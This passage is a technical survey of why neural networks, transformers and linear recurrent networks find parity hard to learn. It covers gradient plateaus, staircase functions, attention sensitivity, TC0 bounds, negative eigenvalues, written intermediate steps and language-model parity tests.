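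In most runs, accuracy stayed at about 50% for a long time and then rose abruptly to 100%. The experiments suggest that the network was not searching at random during this plateau. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any other, but none of a million runs finished much earlier than usual. The length of the plateau depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly on which examples the network saw. Training time also depended on k instead of growing like 2ⁿ, even though nothing in the networks directed the search toward small sets.

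### Progress during the plateau

Although no wrong parity correlates with the label, a hidden unit's response is a mixture of many parities, and this mixture gives the gradient a small signal. Consider a ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. It is on when at least half of its inputs are +1, which is a majority vote. The gradient of its weight on input i is proportional to the average of

y × xᵢ × [the unit is on].

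The product y × xᵢ is the parity of the other k − 1 relevant inputs if input i is relevant, and a parity of k + 1 inputs if it isn't. A majority vote correlates more strongly with the parity of k − 1 inputs, so the weights on the relevant inputs receive larger updates.

With 21 inputs, four of them relevant, the average gradient is 0.0046 in size for a relevant input and 0.0008 for an irrelevant one, with the opposite sign. One accurate gradient is therefore enough to find the relevant inputs among 5,985 candidate sets. But an accurate gradient requires many examples, since an average over 23,000 random ones still has a typical error as large as 0.0046. In general, with n inputs of which k are relevant, the signal shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes about nᵏ⁻¹ examples.

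Barak and colleagues proved that a ReLU network learns sparse parity, the parity of k of the n input bits, when k is even and the starting weights are +1 or −1. The number of hidden units depends on k but not on n. The proof requires batches of about nᵏ log n examples, so nearly all the computation goes into estimating the gradient. It does not cover the small batches that also succeeded in the experiments.

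A simpler network shows where the plateau comes from. Divide the inputs into k groups, each containing one relevant input, and let the output be the product of k weighted sums, one for each group. If all weights start at 1 and training rewards agreement with the label, the averaged gradient changes only the relevant weights. Each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1, so their common value w satisfies

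dw/dt = wᵏ⁻¹.

For k above 2, w reaches a value W at time (1 − W²⁻ᵏ)/(k − 2) and becomes infinite at time 1/(k − 2). With k = 4 and 100 inputs in each group, a relevant input stands out against the other 99 only when its weight is about 10. By then, 99% of the time until w becomes infinite has passed. The weights grow throughout, but the network's output is close to a guess until almost the end.

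Barak and colleagues found the same hidden progress in ordinary networks, where the largest change in any weight since the start of training rose steadily while the loss and accuracy stayed flat. Some wide networks with polynomial units had no plateau, so one is not inevitable when learning parity.

Yiwen Kou and colleagues brought the theory closer to the query bound in 2024. They used sign gradient descent, which moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction its gradient indicates, however small the gradient is. Their network learns the parity of k inputs from about nᵏ⁻¹ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each example contributes to the gradients of weights on all n inputs, so this corresponds to roughly nᵏ queries. (For k = 2, this agrees with the nearly linear number of examples in Glasgow's theorem on XOR.)

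### Fixed features are not enough

The networks in these experiments had to change their hidden units. If the hidden features are instead fixed before training, as in a kernel method or an extremely wide network whose weights barely move, D features can cover only about D parities, because each feature's squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most a constant.

Barak and colleagues give a precise version based on earlier work. If six of 100 inputs are relevant, there are 1.19 billion candidate parities. With any million fixed features, scaled so that the feature vector has length at most 1, and output weights of total length at most 3, the average hinge loss (a standard classification loss) stays above 0.9 for some of these parities, compared with 1 for a machine that always outputs 0. A network that can adjust its hidden layer needs only six ReLU units to represent any one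 of these parities. The theorem does not exclude using larger output weights to greatly amplify faint signals, but such a solution would be very sensitive to noise.

With uniform inputs, this comparison is slightly unfair to fixed features, because learning the hidden layer also becomes very slow as k grows. Amit Daniely and Eran Malach made it fairer in 2020 by changing the inputs. In half of their examples all the inputs are random, and in the other half the relevant inputs, whose number is odd, all equal the label. Each relevant input therefore agrees with the label in three quarters of all examples. This correlation lets gradient descent find the relevant inputs, and a network with one hidden layer learns the parity in polynomial time. With fixed features, either the number of features or the size of the weights must grow exponentially with k, because the learner still has to compute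 the parity on the random half.

### Staircases

A target can also contain its own clues. Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz studied functions such as

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

which they called staircases. The last term is a parity of three inputs, but a network can reach it in steps. The target correlates with x₁ alone, so a hidden unit soon gets a weight on x₁. Its response then depends on x₁, and the gradient of its weight on x₂ picks up the term x₁x₂. Once the unit also responds to x₂, the same happens with x₃. At each stage the network has to find only one new input.

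The leap of a function is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds, when the terms are ordered to make this number as small as possible. The staircase above has leap 1. Without its middle term it has leap 2, and the parity of k inputs has leap k. Abbe and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that training time grows like n to the power of the leap, or n² if the leap is 1, and proved a version of this for normally distributed inputs and a modified training procedure. Parity is therefore hard to learn because it lacks terms with fewer inputs to build on, and not just because it is a product of many inputs.

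### Nearly full parities

If a parity depends on all but one of the n inputs, there are only n candidates, and if it depends on all of them, there is only one. The query bound is then no obstacle. But gradient training may still fail, as Abbe and colleagues showed in 2025. Networks whose starting weights are all +1 or −1 learn these nearly full parities efficiently. Adding normally distributed noise of a large enough fixed size to those starting weights prevents efficient learning.

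The reason is easiest to see for full parity, which depends on all n inputs. When inputs and weights are all +1 or −1, a hidden unit's weighted sum is n minus twice the number of places where their signs differ. Whether that number is odd or even determines the parity, up to a sign fixed by the weights. Each hidden unit therefore starts with a sum that determines the answer, and random noise in the weights makes the answer harder to recover. Success on this problem depends mostly on the choice of starting weights.

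### Width, precision and time

More hidden units could in principle make up for imprecise gradients. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, worked out the exchange rate for sparse parity. They measure a hidden layer by its effective width, roughly the number of independent features needed to approximate all its units, so near-copies count once. If each entry of the gradient has an error of up to τ, the effective width has to be about

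nᵏ⁻¹ × τ²,

up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on k. Below that, the gradient may look the same for several targets, and a learner that leaves its hidden weights alone when the feedback is zero never starts. Averaging over N new examples makes τ² about 1/N, so the effective width times N has to be about nᵏ⁻¹. With 100 inputs and k = 4, the product is about a million.

A wide layer helps because its units can specialise. A unit that reads only a group of s inputs correlates more strongly with parities inside that group, at about s^(−(k−1)/2). But it takes about (n/s)ᵏ⁻¹ log n groups to make sure some group contains all k relevant inputs. Once training has found those inputs, a number of units proportional to k can represent the parity, so most of the width is no longer needed.

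This measure may explain why Barak and colleagues saw diminishing returns from extra units. Singh and colleagues ignore the signs of the weights because reversing them changes the sign of a parity signal but not its size, so a thousand units whose starting weights are all +1 or −1 count as one unit.

### Faster grokking

When Barak and colleagues reused a limited set of examples instead of drawing new ones, networks often fitted the training data perfectly long before they could predict new cases. This delayed and sudden generalisation is called grokking. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) attributes the delay to gradients that are much larger in some directions than in others. Training makes quick progress in the directions with large gradients, which may be enough to fit the examples, but slow progress in the rest.

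One method rescales the gradient of each layer so that it has the same size in all its principal directions. In a two-dimensional model that can be solved exactly, ordinary training with large starting weights needs time proportional to 1/ε to generalise, where ε is the variance of the weaker input. With rescaling, the time no longer depends on ε. On sparse parity, networks trained this way generalised much sooner than with ordinary gradient descent.

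Rescaling makes more efficient use of the information in a gradient but adds none. The query bound therefore does not change for a learner that sees only approximate averages over fresh data. The method shortens the delay between fitting and generalising, which is different from slowing the growth in the computation required as n and k increase.

### Hard to learn without bad minima

Parity can be hard to learn for reasons other than training getting stuck in local minima. This is the case for tree tensor networks, which Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. Each node in a tree tensor network combines the outputs of the nodes below it using a function that is linear in each output separately, such as a product. A tree of products can compute parity, but statistical query learners cannot find an unknown parity with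 these models, just as they cannot with neural networks.

Furman and colleagues proved that, if the network can represent the target, every local minimum whose weights are as small as possible is a best solution. From any worse point, some path leads to a lower error without the error ever rising along the way, as in the XOR network with two hidden units. They checked both main theorems in Lean.

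The obstacles are saddle points. Near a saddle point that corresponds to a half-learned parity of n inputs, moving a small distance r can lower the error by at most about r^(n/2), which is about 10⁻¹⁰ for 20 inputs and a distance of 0.1. A descending path exists, but the surface is so flat that gradient descent may take extremely long to find it. Furman and colleagues proved how flat the surface is but did not prove how long training takes. Their result fits the finding that the gradient contains almost no information about the target. It also means that removing bad minima would not be enough to make parity easy to learn.

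### Parity in unlabelled data

Parity is also hard to learn when it is a property of the data instead of a label. Among random n-bit strings with an even number of 1s, any n − 1 bits look random, so the rule is detectable only from all n together. Kumar and colleagues studied networks that learn to generate such data. In a small model of the process, the gradient for learning the rule is proportional to (1 − 2r)ⁿ, where r measures how far the model is from the solution. With 100 bits and r = 0.1, this factor is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

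The same failure occurs with data from the toric code, a scheme for protecting quantum information. Each physical error flips two of the code's checks, so the number of failed checks is always even. On a grid of 7 by 7 checks, a convolutional network learned the distribution well at low error rates. Above an error rate of about 11%, where the pairs of failed checks are no longer recognisable from nearby bits, it failed to learn the parity rule. Recurrent networks and transformers also had difficulty with such data, even though both read the bits one after another and would need to track only whether the count so far is odd or even.

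## Can transformers and recurrent networks compute parity?

Transformers and recurrent networks can both compute parity. Recurrent networks learn it easily, but transformers rarely learn it for long inputs unless they write out intermediate steps.

A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and carries a state from each step to the next. For parity, the state can be a single bit that starts at 0 and changes by one XOR per step:

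hₜ = hₜ₋₁ XOR xₜ.

On the input 1011, the state is 1, 1, 0 and then 1, and the last value is the parity of the whole string. The XOR network with one hidden unit and direct connections can carry out each step, so two threshold units, reused with the same weights for each bit, can compute the parity of a string of any length.

### Reading every position at once

A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, processes all positions of its input at the same time, through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from the other positions. The weights are positive, add up to 1, and come from scores that compare the positions' contents. A small feedforward network then processes the result at each position separately.

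A transformer's number of layers doesn't grow with the input, so a transformer that answers immediately cannot carry out n XORs one after another. It has to compute the parity from all the bits at once, as the networks with one hidden layer do.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, showed why this is difficult. One proof covers hard attention, where each position attends only to the position with the highest score. Fixing a small fraction of the input bits at values that receive the highest scores makes attention ignore nearly all the others. After this is repeated for each layer, the output depends on at most a constant number of the bits that were not fixed, however long the input is. Parity depends on all of those bits, so a hard-attention transformer cannot compute it on long inputs. Hahn adapted the idea from the restrictions that Furst,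 Saxe and Sipser used to prove limits on AND/OR circuits, but needed a new way to choose which bits to fix.

Practical transformers use soft attention, which averages over all positions. If the attention scores lie between −1 and 1, no position among 1,000 can receive more than about 0.7% of the weight. Hahn proved that, if the network's other operations are smooth, changing one symbol in an input of length n changes the final activation by at most a constant divided by n. But changing one bit always reverses the parity, so as the input gets longer, the network must give nearly the same probability to strings with opposite answers.

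This result limits the network's confidence but not its accuracy. A network that gives odd strings a probability of 0.5001 and even strings 0.4999 still classifies every string correctly.

### A transformer that computes parity

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a two-layer transformer that computes parity. Their construction starts from the alternating-sign parity network of 1986. It adds a marker at position 0, where the answer appears. Let n be the number of positions, including the marker, and s the number of 1s.

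1. The first layer's attention gives every position the same weight, so each position receives the averages s/n and 1/n.
2. Position i already has the value i/n. Its feedforward network computes [ReLU(s − i − 1) − 2 × ReLU(s − i) + ReLU(s − i + 1)]/n, which is 1/n at position s and 0 everywhere else. The count has now become a location.
3. The second layer applies attention twice in parallel, once with more weight on odd positions and once with more weight on even ones. Subtracting the second result from the first gives a positive number if s is odd and a negative number if s is even.

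If n is even, this number has magnitude 2 tanh(c)/n², where c sets how heavily the attention is weighted toward odd or even positions. With 999 bits and c = 1, the network gives odd strings a probability of 0.5000004 and even strings 0.4999996. Chiang and Cholak implemented the construction, and it made no mistakes on random strings of up to 1,000 bits.

Layer normalisation can restore the confidence. This standard part of a transformer subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Chiang and Cholak added a layer that erases everything except the final number and its negative. Normalisation then scales this pair to a fixed size, however small it was, so the designer can make the network as confident as they like on strings of any length. But in practice, software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and this made the confidence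 decline again on longer strings.

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but when Chiang and Cholak tried to train transformers on parity, training failed, as it had for earlier researchers.

### Why training rarely finds the solution

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the failure to sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes that flip a function's output at a given input. The average sensitivity over all 100-bit strings is 100 for parity, about 8 for majority, and 1 for a function that copies the first bit.

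A transformer can compute a very sensitive function only if it has large weights or if layer normalisation strongly amplifies small differences. Hahn and Rofin proved that if the weights are bounded, computing parity requires amplification that grows with the length of the input. Layer normalisation amplifies strongly when it divides by a number close to zero, and a slight change in the weights can make that number several times larger.

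Their main theorem concerns transformers that compute parity with outputs of −1 and +1. If the weights of such a transformer change by a tiny random amount, the average squared change in its output on long enough inputs is at least close to 1, which is the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. This holds however small the change is, though smaller changes may need longer inputs. The theorem requires activation vectors with many more dimensions than the transformer has layers, as in most transformers.

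Weights that compute parity therefore lie at sharp, isolated points, which gradient descent is unlikely to find. The theorem also explains why a transformer that has learned parity on short strings tends to fail on longer ones. Its weights are slightly wrong, and the resulting error grows with the length of the string.

In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, this sharpness increased steadily with length for parity. For majority, the first bit and the mean, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly increased. Training succeeded on parity in some runs, including 39 runs on 25-bit strings, and in those runs the sharpness jumped just as the error fell to zero. Transformers can therefore learn parity for strings of a fixed, modest length, but not reliably. Hahn and Rofin's theorem describes the shape of the error surface, not the path that training takes across it. It applies to transformers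 in which every position can attend to every other, while most language models let a position attend only to earlier ones.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that, when layer normalisation has no added constant, the transformer weights that compute parity at every input length have zero volume. The argument relies on strings for which changing any single bit leaves the output the same. Majority has exponentially many such strings, but parity has none because every single-bit change alters it. With random weights, such a transformer almost surely computes a function that has many of these strings once the inputs are long enough.

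The volume argument alone does not support Kövér and colleagues' conclusion that parity is provably unlearnable. A random start will almost surely miss a region without volume, but training could still move towards it, just as it can converge to a single lowest point. They write that a precise link between sensitivity and what optimisation can find is still missing. Their theorem also rules out learning the function that copies the first bit, which transformers learn well at ordinary lengths. The theorem is best read as a limit on one set of weights that has to work for every length.

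The results since 2019 are therefore compatible. Averaging makes each bit's influence small, layer normalisation can amplify it, and networks that depend on this amplification are too fragile for training to find easily.

### The TC0 bound

Parity also falls within the best-known upper bound on what transformers can compute. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in TC0, the class of constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits. The proof assumes that each number in the network has at most a constant times log n bits of precision, where n is the input length. For an input of a million symbols, log₂ n is about 20 bits, enough to store a position or a count. With unlimited precision, a single activation could store the entire input.

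The circuits are also uniform, so one program with very little memory can generate the circuit for any input length. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) reports that Merrill and Sabharwal later proved the bound under a stricter definition of uniformity. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to precision far higher than is practical.

Merrill and Sabharwal see the bound as a consequence of parallelism, since any architecture that does most of its computation in parallel will probably face a similar limit. But parity is in TC0, so the bound does not explain transformers' trouble with it, which comes from training.

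### Linear recurrence and the number −1

Ordinary recurrent networks are slow to train on long inputs because each step has to wait for the one before. Linear recurrent networks, such as Mamba and DeltaNet, avoid the wait by updating the state with

hₜ = A(xₜ)hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ),

where A and B depend on the current input but not on the state. Any run of consecutive updates then combines into a single update of the same form, so a computer can process many stretches of the input in parallel.

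An update that is linear in the state can still compute XOR. The normal form of h XOR x is h + x − 2hx, which equals (1 − 2x)h + x, so setting A to 1 − 2x and B to x is enough. When x is 0, A is 1 and the state stays the same. When x is 1, A is −1 and the update replaces h with 1 − h.

The standard versions of Mamba and DeltaNet cannot do this because their multipliers lie between 0 and 1. On a string of 1s, a multiplier that is never negative moves the state in only one direction. With A = 0.9 and B = 1, for example, the state climbs from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71 and approaches 10. If the computer rounds to three decimal places, the state stops changing after about 70 steps, but the parity keeps alternating.

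In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved this for states with many dimensions, where A is a matrix. An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which it scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. If all the eigenvalues of A in every layer are real and non-negative, a linear recurrent network with finite precision cannot compute parity for strings of every length. Sarrof and colleagues had already proved this for diagonal matrices, the kind Mamba uses.

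The repair requires no extra computation. For Mamba, Grazzi and colleagues replaced each multiplier s with 2s − 1, which extends the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], and they made a similar change to DeltaNet. They trained each network on strings of 3 to 40 bits and tested it on strings of 40 to 256. Each score below is the best of three runs, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Network | Eigenvalue range | Parity score |
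|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.02 |
| sLSTM (nonlinear recurrent) | – | 1.00 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.00 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.00 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.02 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.00 |

The wider range did no serious harm to language modelling with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and it improved DeltaNet's predictions of code and mathematical text. But it isn't enough for counting in threes, which requires complex eigenvalues that rotate the state. Repeating an update with real eigenvalues leads to at most two alternating states.

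*Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) argues that to compute parity, a single layer must have multipliers (eigenvalues) that depend on the input and can be negative. S4D, an earlier linear model, can have negative multipliers, but they are the same for every input. A constant multiplier of −1 flips the state's sign for 0s as well as 1s, so it never produces the product hx that XOR needs. Mamba's multipliers depend on the input but can't be negative.

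### Writing out the partial parities

A transformer that generates text can also use its own output as a kind of memory. If it writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, each new symbol is the XOR of the last one it wrote and the next input bit. The number of steps then grows with the length of the input, as in a recurrent network.

Writing out the partial parities removes the difficulty with sensitivity. The complete parity of 300 bits has sensitivity 300, but each written step depends on only two bits. Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity of a step stays bounded for any finite-state machine, a device that has a fixed number of states and updates its current state with each symbol. When they trained transformers to write the partial parities, the sharpness stayed low even for about 300 bits.

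Written steps also help when the learner doesn't know which bits matter. If the training examples include the partial parities, each step adds only one unknown bit to a parity that the learner already has, as with the staircase functions of the previous section. With ten relevant bits among 1,000, the learner can do ten searches of at most 1,000 candidates each, instead of searching all sets of ten bits.

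In 2024, Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn sparse parity in a single gradient update if training supplies the correct partial parities at every step. They also proved that gradient methods with limited precision need many updates without those partial parities. The same year, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed is polynomial with written steps and exponential without them. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) shows that, for any set of relevant bits, some transformer writes out exactly this sequence of steps.

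All this assumes that someone supplies the steps or that the model discovers them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards complete answers, has trouble discovering a long chain by chance. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, designed a task to show this. For each of 16 input bits Xᵢ, the model writes a bit Yᵢ of its own choice and then a bit Zᵢ, which must equal

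Zᵢ₋₁ XOR Xᵢ XOR Yᵢ.

Random answers satisfy all 16 conditions once in 65,536 attempts, so the model almost never earns the full reward.

Their method reveals the beginning of a correct solution and asks the model to finish it. If only the last step is missing, even a guess is right half the time. The method reveals less of the solution as the model improves on an example, and more if the model struggles. Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, learned the task this way in fewer than 700 iterations from 1,024 examples. Supervised training followed by ordinary reinforcement learning never earned more than the small reward for writing the right number of bits. An earlier method that also revealed partial solutions, but did not adapt to the model's progress, reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

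The comparison used a small, fixed set of examples, so it doesn't show that supervised training would fail with more data. Amani and colleagues also found no benefit for models already trained on most of the problem types.

### Large language models on parity

Large language models have made mistakes on short strings when they had to answer directly. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then a leading model, without tools or written reasoning. The model gave the correct parity for every string of up to four bits but answered 1 for 11000, which contains two 1s, so its parity is 0.

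Sato's deliberately strict measure is the greatest length at which a model makes no mistakes, so one error among the 32 five-bit strings sets the limit at four. The model's accuracy on longer strings could still be high. Language models also receive text in chunks that may contain several digits, so their task differs from reading five separate bits.

Models that reason in writing before they answer can handle much longer inputs, but they still make errors. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) gave strings of 2 to 500 bits to five such models, all open models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Parity was one of four tasks, along with adding a list of numbers, checking brackets and finding an item in a list. Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with length towards a floor.

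Random, independent errors in the written XORs would produce this pattern for parity. They would accumulate as errors do when a learner combines noisy labels. With an average of one error per 1,000 steps, accuracy would be 91% for 100 bits and 68% for 500.

In the study by Laber and colleagues, larger models handled longer inputs, but the gain was smaller than the increase in size. On the addition task, the 70-billion-parameter model was 47 times as large as the smallest model, and the length scale over which accuracy declined was about 14 times as long. The larger models' solutions were not noticeably shorter.

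These results concern GPT-5.2 and a family of older open models, and stronger models have since appeared. A model that can run code doesn't need to compute parity in its own layers, because a one-line program can count the 1s and check whether the total is odd. Sato notes that a calculator could likewise remove the limit on multiplication, although a model may still attempt a small problem itself and get it wrong.

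### Connectedness needs more depth, but not much

Connectedness, the other famous example from 1969, appears to be harder than parity for a transformer. The problem is usually to decide whether a path joins two chosen points in a graph, which is a set of points with links between some of them. A picture can be turned into a graph by treating each black square as a point and linking neighbouring black squares. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could solve this problem for graphs of every size, TC0 would contain every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only logarithmically with the size of the input, which most complexity theorists doubt.

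However, the number of layers can grow very slowly. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that 18 + 2 log₂ n layers are enough for n points, with the logarithm rounded up. Their transformer uses the repeated doubling described earlier, with two layers for each doubling.

For a picture of 100 by 100 squares, this construction needs 46 layers, far fewer than the roughly 10,000 implied by the guess in the comment posted under Minsky's name. But it also needs n³ blank positions as working space, which is a trillion for this picture. With 32 layers, it can handle graphs of up to 128 points.

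Whether an entire picture is connected is a slightly different question from whether a path joins two points. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives a construction for this question that also has logarithmic depth, with a width that is a small power of the graph's size. The guess fits better with graph neural networks, which pass information only along the graph's links. The same paper cites a proof that their depth must grow like a power of the graph's size. If a spiral of black squares fills half the picture, information moving one square per layer would take about 5,000 layers to travel from end to end. Attention avoids this by connecting distant positions directly.

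Minsky and Papert suspected that parity and connectedness were both inherently serial. Parity is not serial for threshold circuits, which can compute it in two layers for inputs of any length. Connectedness probably does need more steps as the input grows, but the number of steps grows only logarithmically.

Trained transformers can also make use of additional layers, at least on a related problem. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, a task that fixed-depth transformers probably cannot solve at every length. Doubling the length a network could handle took about five more layers. By their fitted formula, six layers can handle about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers about 310. Widening a six-layer network helped far less, since each doubling of the width added only about seven rearrangements.

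*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) finds that transformers learn a general algorithm for connectedness only from suitable training data. It also cites tests in which leading language models were almost perfect on small graphs, and others in which the task became harder for transformers to learn as the graphs grew.
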